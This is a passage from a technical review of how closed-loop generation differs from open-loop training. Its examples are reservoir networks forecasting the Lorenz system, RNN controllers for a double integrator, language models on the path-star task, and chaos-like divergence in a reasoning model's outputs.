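The two readouts differ in how the closed loop responds to a displacement off the plane, which decays at a rate of 1 under the left-hand readout and grows at a rate of 0.3 under the right-hand one. Saqib and Padoan compared closed loops with these two rates, starting each with a displacement of 0.05. In the unstable loop, such a displacement reaches the size of the signal after about 10 time units.

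If all the training states lie on the plane, ordinary regression doesn't determine which readout is chosen. Saqib and Padoan found that, in practice, the choice depends on what remains of the network's starting state in the training data. As they lengthened the training run, one starting state led to a growth rate of 0 and another to −2.41. A penalty on large output weights would favour the smallest exact readout, whose rate is about −2.47. But small weights don't guarantee stability in general, since Rivkind and Barak's rectified units became unstable with the smallest weights that fitted their target.

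### Closed-loop derivatives on an open-loop trajectory

When the loop is closed, the Lyapunov exponents on φ(A) fall into two groups. Tangential exponents are the growth rates of small displacements along φ(A), and they should match the exponents of the source, including the positive one that makes it chaotic. Transverse exponents are the growth rates of small displacements away from φ(A). If any of these is positive, the network leaves φ(A) and its climate changes.

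An unstable network that runs freely leaves the neighborhood of φ(A) too soon for these exponents to be measured. Lu and colleagues therefore drove the network with recorded Lorenz data, which kept it near φ(A), and computed the Jacobian at each state as though the loop were closed. The open-loop Jacobian at the same states would have given the conditional exponents, which can all be negative even in a network that fails. As with the loop gain in the previous section, a recording is enough to find the instability if the calculation includes the path from output back to input.

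### Two networks with nearly the same input strength

For the Lorenz experiments, Lu and colleagues used 2,000 units and supplied all three coordinates as input. They scaled the random internal connections to a spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of 0.9. They discarded the first 100 time units as a transient, then trained the readout on 3,000 samples from the next 60, with a small penalty on large output weights. They then varied the input strength, a single factor that multiplies all the input weights, and fitted a new readout each time.

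The forecasts at input strengths of 0.012 and 0.014 were about equally good, and both followed the real signal for roughly 10 time units, or nine Lyapunov times. To examine the climate, Lu and colleagues plotted each peak of z against the next one over 300 time units. For the real system, these points form a sharp curve. The network with strength 0.014 stayed near the curve throughout. The one with strength 0.012 began near it but then settled into a cycle of two alternating peaks that is not on the Lorenz attractor.

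The largest transverse exponent crosses zero between the two, at an input strength of about 0.013. The exponents corresponding to the Lorenz system's 0.91 and 0 hardly change near the crossing, so it can't be predicted from them. To check the result directly, Lu and colleagues compared the velocity of the network's output with the velocity the Lorenz equations give at the same point. They counted an escape when the discrepancy exceeded 20 within 800 time units. Escapes occurred at exactly the input strengths where the transverse exponent was positive.

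An unstable network takes time to escape. For each strength at which the network failed, Lu and colleagues restarted the forecast from 1,000 different points and measured how fast the discrepancy grew. The rate roughly matched the transverse exponent, most closely for strengths between 0.010 and 0.013. The average length of the transient is therefore inversely proportional to the exponent. If escape means a thousandfold growth in the discrepancy, it takes about 69 time units with an exponent of 0.1 and 690 with an exponent of 0.01, so an unstable network just beyond the crossing can reproduce the correct climate for hundreds of time units before it escapes.

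Lu and colleagues chose such weak inputs to produce failures. With the penalty on large weights, the transverse exponents of ten other random networks were negative on average and varied little at every input strength from 0.05 to 0.5. Without the penalty, the exponents were higher and varied much more from network to network.

### Conditional exponents and the attractor's dimension

A closed loop can be stable and have a convincing climate (long-term statistics) but still get the attractor's fine structure wrong. Hart (2024), in *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers*, traced this error to the speed of the listening network.

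The Kaplan–Yorke formula estimates an attractor's fractal dimension from its Lyapunov exponents. One sums the exponents from the largest down for as long as the total stays at or above zero. The estimate is the number of exponents in that sum, plus the sum divided by the size of the next exponent. For the Lorenz system this gives 2 + 0.91/14.6, or about 2.06. The attractor is almost a surface, and the extra 0.06 reflects its many thin layers.

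A listening network acts as a filter on its input. If the effect of its starting state fades more slowly than the source contracts, the network cannot follow the contraction, and its largest conditional exponent replaces −14.6 in the dimension formula. An exponent of −5 would raise the dimension to 2.18, and one of −1 would raise it to 2.91.

Hart tested whether the error persists in free running. For each of a range of spectral radii, he trained 1,000 networks of 300 units on the Lorenz system and kept the ten whose output best matched the source's frequency spectrum. These networks all reproduced the exponents 0.91 and 0 very well. They reproduced −14.6 only when the largest conditional exponent during listening was far more negative than that. Otherwise, the third closed-loop exponent roughly equaled the largest conditional exponent, and the dimension was too high. The estimates became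 unreliable above a spectral radius of about 0.8, below the values near 1 that practitioners usually recommend.

Errors in the exponents don't always affect the dimension. Hart repeated the test on the Qi system, which has four variables and exponents of 3.26, 0, −4.14 and −35.12. Slow networks got the last exponent wrong, but the dimension stayed correct because its formula uses only the first three. A spectral radius of up to about 0.9 also worked for the Qi system, which led Hart to treat the conditional exponent as the better guide.

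Conditional exponents exist only while the network has a separate driver. Measuring one requires disturbing the network while keeping its input signal unchanged. In closed loop the input is computed from the disturbed state, so keeping it unchanged would open the loop again. The closed-loop network has only its own exponents, one for each unit. In networks he had selected for success, Hart found that some of these exponents often match the source's, while the others stay close to the earlier conditional exponents. In Saqib and Padoan's example, the conditional exponents are −1, −2 and −3, but with the unstable readout the closed-loop exponents are 0, 0 and 0.3.

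### Limiting what the feedback can change

Researchers have recently tried to make the closed loop stable by design. In a tanh network with internal weights W, input weights W_in and output weights W_out, closing the loop replaces W with W + W_in·W_out. Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics*, examined the eigenvalues of both matrices. In discrete time, the size of an eigenvalue is the factor by which a pattern of activity shrinks or grows at each step, so a size just below 1 means slow decay. In one ordinary 200-unit network trained on the Lorenz system, closing the loop moved 23 eigenvalues outside the circle that had contained all of them in the open loop. The Lorenz system has three variables, so three would have been enough, and Oishi and colleagues attribute the instability to the extra ones.

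They fix this by taking the input weights from a three-dimensional subspace that W maps into itself. Feedback enters the network only through the input weights, so it can change only three eigenvalues, and the other 197 keep their open-loop values. If those 197 directions are stable with the loop open, they are also stable with it closed, at least for small activity, where tanh is nearly linear.

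Tests on the full nonlinear networks support the design. In one comparison, Oishi and colleagues disturbed 500 states and closed the loop. An ordinary network returned to the Lorenz attractor from 71% of them, and the redesigned network returned from all 500. Across 20 networks of each kind, the ordinary ones forecast for a median of 12.4 Lyapunov times (range 2.4 to 17.0) and the redesigned ones for a median of 17.2 (range 16.7 to 17.8). The redesigned networks also recovered the negative exponent every time, which the ordinary ones almost never did.

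*Slow-spectrum preshaping for reservoir computing* (Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, reports that this design fails when the network receives only x. The states of ordinary networks formed the familiar two lobes during listening, so they contained information about y and z. But in closed loop, the exponent that should have been 0 came within 0.1 of it in only 3 of 20 networks, and it was often large and positive. The redesigned network did worse, failing almost immediately. It loses its past inputs so quickly that the chosen subspace contains little beyond the current x, which isn't enough to locate a point on the attractor.

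Oishi and colleagues solved this by giving W two eigenvalues of size 1 before choosing the input weights, so that the subspace retains a history of x. After training, three eigenvalues lay near the unit circle and the rest had not moved. The new networks forecast reliably and reproduced the right climate over a wide range of settings. Hart had wondered whether a network with a single input variable would have to trade memory against fast contraction. In these networks, a few directions hold the memory while the others contract quickly. Slow eigenvalues could destroy the echo state property, so they checked the conditional exponents and found that the network still synchronized with the Lorenz signal for reasonable choices. Confusingly, they also call the transverse exponents of the closed loop "conditional", which Hart's definition excludes.

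### A signal that no smooth network can generate stably

For some signals, the fourth condition is impossible to meet exactly. Lu (2026), in *An Arrow of Time in Stable Autonomous Generation*, trained one 500-unit network on a Lorenz trajectory and another on the same trajectory played backwards. During teacher forcing, both followed their signals closely. After Lu closed the loop, the forward network kept the two-lobed shape for the 80 time units shown, while the backward network developed a large oscillation.

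Lu also proved that no smooth, finite-dimensional system running without input can have an attracting set from which a continuous readout produces the reversed Lorenz motion exactly. Adding units or changing the training method therefore wouldn't help. The proof matters because one pair of networks would be weak evidence on its own.

Reversing time turns the fast contraction towards the attractor into equally fast expansion away from it. A stable generator would need a correction that pulls stray states back but is zero on the attractor itself, so that the motion there is unchanged. The Lorenz attractor consists of layers packed arbitrarily close together, which leaves almost no room between them for a smooth correction that vanishes on every layer. Lu offers this argument only as motivation, and the proof instead shows that stable generation would force the output's entropy, the rate at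 which a chaotic signal produces new information, to zero. A simple cycle has no such layers, and a network can generate it stably in either direction. The theorem does not establish how well a network could approximate the reversed signal.

### What listening leaves in the closed loop

Once the loop is closed, the network receives no outside input and generates its own trajectory. The form of that trajectory still comes from the listening phase, because the regression fitted the readout to the states that the signal drove the network through. If the readout were exact, the network would follow the same trajectory as if it had kept listening to the source.

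As with the one-unit network, the generated trajectory can also be input-driven, because a second copy of a contracting network would converge to that trajectory when fed the recorded output. The copy would converge whether the output was a faithful Lorenz signal or the false two-peak cycle, so convergence in the replay is not evidence that the climate is right.

A network that listens to a signal is trained only on the states that the signal reaches. Erofeev and colleagues ran their closed-loop network for four million Lyapunov times without a collapse. In long runs its output matched the distributions of all four species, including the rare extremes. Its accuracy fell when they started it far from the attractor, in states that the training data did not cover. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) points out that the problem is worse for a source with several attractors, because a small error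 at one step can push the trajectory into the region that leads to the wrong attractor. Hart notes that even a network that has learned a single attractor correctly may contain others that were never in its training data, and that it will end on one of them when it runs freely from some starting states.

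## Networks trained on supplied inputs and tested on their own outputs

The reservoir networks in the last two sections learned only their output weights. When training changes all the weights, the choice between open and closed loop also affects what the network learns during training. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, gave two recurrent networks the same architecture and starting weights, then trained one in open loop and the other in closed loop. Midway through training, the open-loop network became much worse at the task it was meant to learn.

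### Steering a mass by its position

The main task was to control a double integrator, a standard exercise in control engineering. A mass moves along a line without friction, and at each step the network gives it a push u:

position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)
velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) + u(t).

The network has to bring the mass to rest at zero, but its only input is the position. The loss is the squared distance of position and velocity from zero, averaged over an episode of 50 steps.

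Each network had 100 tanh units. The closed-loop network controlled the mass during training, and the training algorithm adjusted its weights to reduce the loss in those episodes. The open-loop network did not control the mass during training. It learned to match the white-noise responses of a teacher network that could already perform the task. Ger and Barak then tested how well both networks controlled the mass.

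In this task, the loop runs through an environment. The network's output is a push on a mass, and its next input is the mass's position, which depends on this push and all the earlier ones. The network never receives the mass's velocity, so the hidden vector is no longer the whole state. The next step depends on the position, velocity and hidden vector together.

### Three stages and a peak

The closed-loop network learned in three stages. In the first, the loss fell quickly as the network learned to push the mass back toward zero, with more force the further away it was. This helps for a few steps, but the mass picks up speed on its way back, overshoots, and swings a little wider each time.

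To damp the swings, the network has to estimate the mass's velocity, which requires remembering earlier positions. During the second stage, the recurrent weights developed this memory while the loss hardly changed. Ger and Barak explain the plateau as a conflict between reducing the error in the next few steps and keeping the mass stable in the long run. Consistent with this explanation, shorter episodes drove the system away from stability and longer ones drove it towards stability. The plateau ended when the swings began to die out. In the third stage, the network learned to bring the mass to zero quickly and without oscillation.

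The open-loop network also improved at first, but then its loss on the real task rose to a sharp peak before recovering. The imitation loss showed little of this change. Over all of training, the imitation loss fell by roughly a factor of 10, while the loss on the real task fell by a factor of about 10,000. The two networks ended with similar control strategies, so open-loop training did eventually produce a working controller, but the imitation loss was a poor indicator of when it had done so.

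Ger and Barak suggest that the peak arises because nothing in the imitation task restrains the output weights, which can grow before the network has a usable estimate of the velocity. Larger weights could then make the swings grow much faster. In a simple calculation, a linear controller that pushes with −0.1 times the position makes the swings grow about 11-fold over 50 steps, and one that pushes with −0.5 times the position makes them grow about 25,000-fold.

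### Eigenvalues of the network and the mass together

Ger and Barak found these stages by computing the eigenvalues of a single matrix for the whole loop:

P = [ A  B·zᵀ ; m·C·A  W ].

A describes how the mass moves by itself, and W describes how the network's hidden vector carries over from one step to the next. The other two blocks connect the mass and the network. B·zᵀ turns the hidden vector into a force on the mass, and m·C·A turns the mass's next position into an input to the network. The second stage ended when every eigenvalue of P had a magnitude below 1, which made the loop stable.

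The eigenvalues of W alone may not show the difference at all. In an invented example with two linear controllers, one pushes with −0.1 times the current position. The other adds to this push a term equal to −0.3 times the change in position since the previous step, so it needs a second unit to store the previous position.

| | Position only | Position and latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, network alone | 0 | 0 |
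| Largest eigenvalue, mass alone | 1 | 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue, network and mass together | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Size of the swings after 50 steps | about 11 times the first | about 0.002 of the first |

When either network is fed recorded positions, the effect of any disturbance disappears within two steps. Only the joint matrix shows that the first network, unlike the second, loses control of the mass. The blocks B·zᵀ and m·C·A correspond to the feedback term that Rivkind and Barak added to their Jacobian, except that here the feedback passes through a system whose own state carries over from step to step.

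Ger and Barak derived their theory for linear networks with very simple recurrent connections, but the tanh networks went through the same stages. The peak also appeared in a harder task, in which the network moved a cursor to follow a target that moved at several frequencies at once. The closed-loop network learned the frequencies from lowest to highest, with a plateau before each new one.

The two networks differed in more than feedback, however. White noise varies randomly, whereas the position of a mass changes smoothly, and Ger and Barak describe the closed-loop test as outside the open-loop network's training distribution. The networks were also trained with different losses. Training a student on positions recorded from the teacher's own episodes would help separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the effect of missing feedback.

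### A star graph with one difficult choice

A language model's output returns as its next input with no environment in between, and training on supplied text can still leave it unable to write the right sequence. Bachmann and Nagarajan built the path-star task to show this. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the end of one particular arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example:

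```
        8 → 2 → 7   (goal)
      ↗
    4 → 9 → 1 → 3
      ↘
        5 → 10 → 6
```

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Every example has new node numbers, so the model can't memorise the graph. Under teacher forcing, it receives the correct path up to each point:

| Path supplied so far | Correct next node | Connections leading on from the last node |
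|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4→8, 4→9, 4→5 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | 8→2 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | 2→7 |

After the first choice, the model only has to find the connection that begins with the previous node and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The first choice requires working backwards from the goal, from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8. Once the model uses the shortcut for all the later nodes, it can learn this search only from its error on the first node, and that error is no smaller when the model gets part of the search right.

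### Accuracy on supplied and self-written paths

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, on 200,000 examples per graph shape, until the models fitted the training data perfectly where they could. In one test on new graphs of the same shape, the models wrote the whole path themselves. In another, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node after the start, right or wrong, and checked whether the model followed that arm to its end. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for Mamba and for the larger transformer, GPT2-Large. Node counts include the start.

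| Graph | Own first node, GPT2-Large | Own first node, Mamba | Supplied first node, GPT2-Large | Supplied first node, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes each | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes each | 49.2 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes each | 19.4 | 20.2 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes each | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.8 | 95.9 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes each | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

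The models followed the arms of the graph almost perfectly but chose among them at random, except on the largest graph, where they had trouble even fitting the training data. This failure differs from the gradual drift of a model on its own text because the decisive error comes at the first step.

The error also shows up under teacher forcing if accuracy is measured separately at each position. Frydenlund notes that when the correct path is supplied, the model gets all the later nodes right but gets the first right only as often as a random guess would. An average over positions hides this. On the graph with two arms of 20 nodes, a model that guesses the first node and gets the other 18 right scores about 97% per node but writes the whole path correctly only half the time. Multiplying the probabilities along the path, as in the equation that relates teacher forcing to generation, gives this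 figure of one half without free running.

Three variations helped to locate the difficulty. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards from the goal, so that every step was a simple lookup, GPT2-Large scored at least 99.6% on every graph. When they replaced the supplied path with uninformative tokens during training, which removed the shortcut, GPT2-Large solved four of six graph shapes almost perfectly, but Mamba solved none. When they trained GPT2-Large on the first node alone, it still performed at chance. The first choice is therefore hard in itself, and the shortcut leaves the model to learn it without help from the rest of the path.

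### Later results on the path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as evidence against next-token training for tasks that need planning, but allowed that workarounds might exist for this particular task. Later work confirmed the failure in the original setting but found many ways to avoid it, several of which keep teacher forcing.

With two million training graphs, all 11 of Frydenlund's runs failed at each of four graph sizes. But all 11 succeeded at every size when the prompt gave the start and goal first and listed the connections of each arm in order. The shortcut was available there too, so it can't cause the failure by itself. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got transformers to learn from fully shuffled lists, for example by sometimes naming a node partway along the arm as the goal. Frydenlund argues that such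 changes let the model practise shorter versions of the search. None of the methods kept working as the graphs grew.

The amount of data and the choice of loss also matter. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on up to 50 million different graphs to predict both the list of connections and the path. Accuracy rose above 95% for most graph shapes. Training failed with the same amount of data when the loss covered only the path. Diffusion models, which can fill in the path in any order, needed far fewer examples because they learned to start from the goal and work backwards.

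Other training objectives also succeed with little data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on three graph shapes with 200,000 examples, using an objective based on predicting the model's next hidden state. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had models memorise one large graph in their weights instead of reading a new one in each prompt. Transformers and Mamba then predicted the first node on unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, even when the first node was the only part of the path they were trained to predict. The original failure therefore comes from one combination of prompt format, data and loss, and is not a general limit on transformers or next-token prediction.

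### A real mechanism that cannot produce the path

Suppose a researcher studies one of the failed models under teacher forcing and asks how it predicts node 2 after 4 and 8. The researcher would correctly find that the model looks up the connection 8→2 and copies the end. The same lookup operates in free running, so if the model starts with 9, it continues to 1 and then to 3 just as reliably. But the lookup can't explain how a model writes the correct path, because it plays no part in choosing the arm.

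Once the first node is in the text, the model follows that arm, whether the node was supplied or the model generated it. In free running, the model generates the node, so the path is self-generated. Supplying the correct node skips the only step at which the model's output determines the path.

The failure on the path-star task comes largely from training rather than from open-loop analysis. Different data or a different loss fixes it with teacher forcing still in place, and an open-loop test of the first node detects it. The double integrator is similar in one respect, because a researcher who knows how the mass moves can find the instability from P without letting the network control anything.

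The objection still leaves open what a researcher may infer from an open-loop result. Trainin and colleagues found that their transformers improved in two jumps with a long plateau between them. They attribute the first jump to learning the individual connections and the second to learning the search from the goal. If they are right, a transformer contains the lookup both on the plateau and after the second jump. An analysis confined to the later nodes of supplied paths could find the same mechanism at both stages, although the transformer can write the path only after the second jump.

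## A reasoning model restarted from slightly different prompts

On the path-star task, a model's whole answer depended on its choice of the first node. In a chain of thought, the decisive choice may come hundreds of tokens in, at a point nobody can identify beforehand. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, ran a reasoning model from pairs of almost identical prompts and tracked the distance between the two runs. They conclude that the model's dynamics show the hallmarks of chaos. Most of their measurements also fit a simpler account, in which the difference between the runs has little effect until it changes one token.

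### Prompts closer together than any two texts

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek R1. Jaca and colleagues used a context window of 3,096 tokens and greedy decoding, which chooses tokens without randomness. Their prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel.

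Changing even one word of a prompt is a large disturbance, so the researchers instead added a small random vector to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts its tokens. The vector had a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005. Rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic would have hidden a much smaller vector, and a much larger one would have changed the first token the model generated. The researchers put the rounding floor in the network's activations at about 0.0005, so rounding may have contributed to the differences they measured.

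After each generated token, they measured the distance between the two runs' last-layer hidden states, mainly as the angle between them, using a sliding window of 16 tokens to reduce noise. They then fitted an exponential curve, d(t) ≈ d₀·e^(λt), to the data from before the distance levelled off. In this curve, λ is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which describes the growth rate over a limited stretch of the run rather than the long-run average.

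### A small gap and then a jump

At first, both runs generate the same tokens. The distance between their hidden states stays small and can shrink, which makes λ negative. Jaca and colleagues call the perturbation latent at this stage because it shows up only in the hidden states. At some step, the runs generate different tokens. Each run's token becomes part of its next input, so the two contexts differ by a whole token, and this difference affects all later predictions. The distance rises abruptly, λ turns positive, and the runs separate until the distance levels off. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern.

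The one-unit network can do the same if it chooses between two tokens instead of producing a smooth output. Let h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + u(t), where u is 1 for token A and 0 for token B. A's score is always 1.376, B's score equals h, and the network picks the higher-scoring token. Two runs start with values of h that differ by 0.016.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Gap, own tokens | Gap if run 2 reads run 1's tokens |
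|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, picks A | 1.016, picks A | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 1.500, picks B | 1.508, picks B | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.750, picks A | 0.754, picks A | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1.375, picks A | 1.377, picks B | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1.688, picks B | 0.689, picks A | 0.999 | 0.001 |

As long as the choices match, both runs add the same number and the gap halves. At step 3 the two states are 0.002 apart but lie on opposite sides of 1.376, so the runs pick different tokens and the gap jumps to almost 1. A gap of 0.0000002 across that threshold would have caused just as large a jump. The original unit fed back a fixed fraction of every change in its state, whereas a hard choice feeds back no change until the two scores switch order, when the whole token changes. The loop gain is therefore zero except at a tie, where it has no finite value.

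### The latent phase as an open-loop measurement

Until their choices differ, both copies of the language model read the same generated tokens, as they would if a recording supplied them. The negative λ is thus a conditional exponent, and closing the loop causes the jump. One could check this by making the second copy continue with the first copy's tokens after the two diverge, as in the last column of the table, but Jaca and colleagues report no such run.

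The distance between the newest hidden states can shrink without the two full states converging, because the altered prompt embeddings remain in the context at full size and later tokens can still use them. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the newest hidden state cannot represent the whole context.

The exponential curves fitted the distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues added a second measure, the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens generated until two runs first differ. They treat its distribution over many pairs of runs as an inverse measure of chaos, similar to the Lyapunov time.

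A weakness of the comparison is that the first-divergence time also depends on how often the model nearly ties between tokens. In a chaotic system, halving the starting disturbance delays the separation by a fixed time, ln 2/λ. If the disturbance instead doesn't grow, and changes a token only when the choice is close, halving it roughly halves the share of steps at which it can do so, and the expected wait roughly doubles. Comparing first-divergence times across a wide range of disturbance sizes could distinguish these two cases.

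### Limiting how far back the model can attend

In a transformer, one position can affect another only through attention, so the altered prompt must act on later tokens that way. Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to the most recent w tokens and measured the first-divergence time again, with a perturbation of 0.0001.

| Attention window | Result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Runs never diverge | Each position attends only to itself, so the disturbance cannot spread |
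| Very small | Runs diverge almost at once | The perturbed tokens just before the answer dominate |
| Intermediate | Runs never diverge | The larger shared context protects the first tokens, and then the prompt leaves the window |
| Large | Runs diverge after a delay | The prompt stays within reach |

The intermediate case is a transformer's version of the fading memory that reservoir networks need. The prompt's influence can outlast the window because each layer can pass it on to later positions. In this model, which has 28 layers, it can travel at most 28 × (w − 1) tokens. If the two runs still agree after that, everything they compute from is identical, so they can't separate later.

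Jaca and colleagues take this experiment to show that attention carries chaotic growth. They add that the exact shape of the curve depends on the size of the perturbation. The experiment does support attention as the carrier, though the architecture already implies this. The evidence for growth is weaker, since a disturbance of constant size that had no effect until a near-tie occurred would also produce delayed divergence in a large window.

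### Stretching within a single pass

Jaca and colleagues computed separate Jacobians for the components of each layer to see which parts of the network amplify a disturbance. The spectral norm of a Jacobian is the largest factor by which it stretches a small change in any direction. In the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, the norm exceeded 1 in every layer. An average over all directions also exceeded 1, except in the first few layers. The norm for attention across the whole sequence also exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

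Normalization counteracts this stretching. It divides a change by the size of the hidden state and removes the component that points along the state. The residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, carries the removed component forward anyway. In the full network, a disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, it was proportional to the original perturbation, down to the rounding floor. These results held qualitatively for a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

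These Jacobians cover a single pass, before the model chooses a token, so they leave out the feedback path, as the clamped ones did in Rivkind and Barak's networks. A norm above 1 in every layer also doesn't guarantee growth across layers, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous one stretched. An earlier paper, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), measured exponents from layer to layer and interpreted positive values as the sensitivity typical of chaos. Those measurements are evidence about depth and provide little information about what happens from one generated token to the next.

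### Rounding errors in place of altered prompts

Nobody seems to have repeated the trajectory experiment on other models. The closest evidence comes from engineers investigating why greedy decoding gives different answers on different machines. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware. Rounding therefore disturbs the computation slightly at every token, whereas Jaca and colleagues disturbed the prompt once.

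Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in 12 setups that varied the type and number of processors and the number of prompts handled at once. Runs produced identical tokens up to some position and different ones afterwards. At one such position, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, against 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The first pair implies that the two words' scores differed by 0.125, which is one rounding step for scores between 16 and 32 in BF16, the 16-bit format the runs used.

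Their comparison of number formats also bears on whether small differences grow between tokens. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the standard deviation of answer length across the 12 setups was about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding in 32 bits is about 65,000 times finer than in BF16. If differences grew exponentially at 0.01 per token, this would delay the divergence by only about 1,100 tokens, and many of these answers must have been much longer than that. Steady exponential growth is therefore hard to reconcile with the result, which makes sense if smaller errors change the order of the top two tokens far less often.

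Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the close choices directly in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They compared two 16-bit formats on six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and between 49% and 100% of the prompts led to different outputs. The smallest model's outputs diverged on 59 of 100 maths problems. At the point of divergence, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9. Error accumulated in the hidden states whether or not the outputs diverged, so its size did not predict which outputs would diverge.

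Du and colleagues then recomputed the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at steps where the top two scores were less than 0.001 apart, about 1% of all steps. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points. Correcting only the top two tokens' scores worked just as well. The correction stopped helping when the machine processed eight or more prompts together. They attribute the divergence in that case mainly to errors from earlier layers.

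A changed token can also change the answer. For one 3-billion-parameter model, Du and colleagues found that switching between the two formats changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of the maths problems. Jaca and colleagues infer from their diverging runs that the model works out the later course of its text as it writes, but their essay-like prompts have no single correct answer to compare.

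### Whether to call it chaos

Chaos requires that hidden states stay bounded and that nearby trajectories keep separating exponentially. Normalization ensures the first, but the second is much less certain. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) credits Jaca and colleagues with measuring how nearby generations diverge, but lists the Lyapunov exponent of generation as unmeasured. The trajectory results also come from a single small model.

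Jaca and colleagues support their case with the shape of the trajectories. Their recurrence plots, which mark pairs of moments when a trajectory is in nearly the same place, resembled those of the Lorenz system. Dimension estimates for the last layer suggested a low-dimensional fractal structure, which random sampling of tokens disrupted. Like Anderson's angles, these are properties of a single undisturbed run and don't show how a disturbance develops. Some of the regularity also came from features of the text, such as numbered suggestions and repeated templates.

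A greedy decoder with a finite window cannot be chaotic in the strict sense, because its output must eventually repeat, as Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*. With two tokens and a window of two, for example, the only full contexts are AA, AB, BA and BB. Greedy decoding always continues a given context in the same way, so one of the four must return within four steps, and from then on the text cycles. In the experiment by Jaca and colleagues, the altered prompt's embeddings match no token in the vocabulary, so the argument applies only after that prompt has left the window. Until then the context keeps growing, and, as Farid notes, a growing context never returns to an earlier state.

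The proof does not show when repetition will start. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, the number of possible contexts has about 16,000 digits, so a run could continue without repeating for longer than anyone could watch, but repetition often starts much sooner. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with little or no randomness in the choice of tokens. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times, and 76% of the responses met this definition.

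A computer simulation of the Lorenz system also has a finite number of states and must eventually repeat, so finiteness alone does not distinguish a reasoning model from it. The more important difference is the size of the smallest possible disturbance. Two states of the simulation can differ by one part in 10¹⁶, so the gap between them can grow exponentially for a long time. Two different token contexts differ by at least one whole token, so there is no small difference whose growth an exponent could measure. In the table's one-unit example, the runs separate even though the gap between them halves at each step as long as their choices match.

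Jaca and colleagues anticipate the objection about discreteness, arguing that their pattern fits the usual picture of "discrete-space chaotic systems", in which nearby trajectories stay together through weakly expanding regions and separate when they reach a strongly expanding one. They accept that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent, and they recommend using such quantities to compare and diagnose models. The rounding studies support their claim about sensitivity, which appears in many models. Their explanation based on expanding regions is less convincing, because the discrete choice of a token is enough to produce the jump.

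When the model samples its tokens at random, two runs can separate even from the same prompt, so prompts have to be compared by the probabilities of the texts they produce. With a finite vocabulary and context window, generation is then a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that this chain has a unique stationary distribution. After enough steps, the probability of any particular text being in the window no longer depends on the prompt. Two prompts can therefore produce very different texts at first but have the same long-run statistics, although convergence takes longer with a larger window.

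Small changes can pass around the loop continuously if the model reads an average of its predicted tokens instead of a single chosen token. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) found chaos in such loops but did not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in the same sense.

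## A language model fed the average of its predicted tokens

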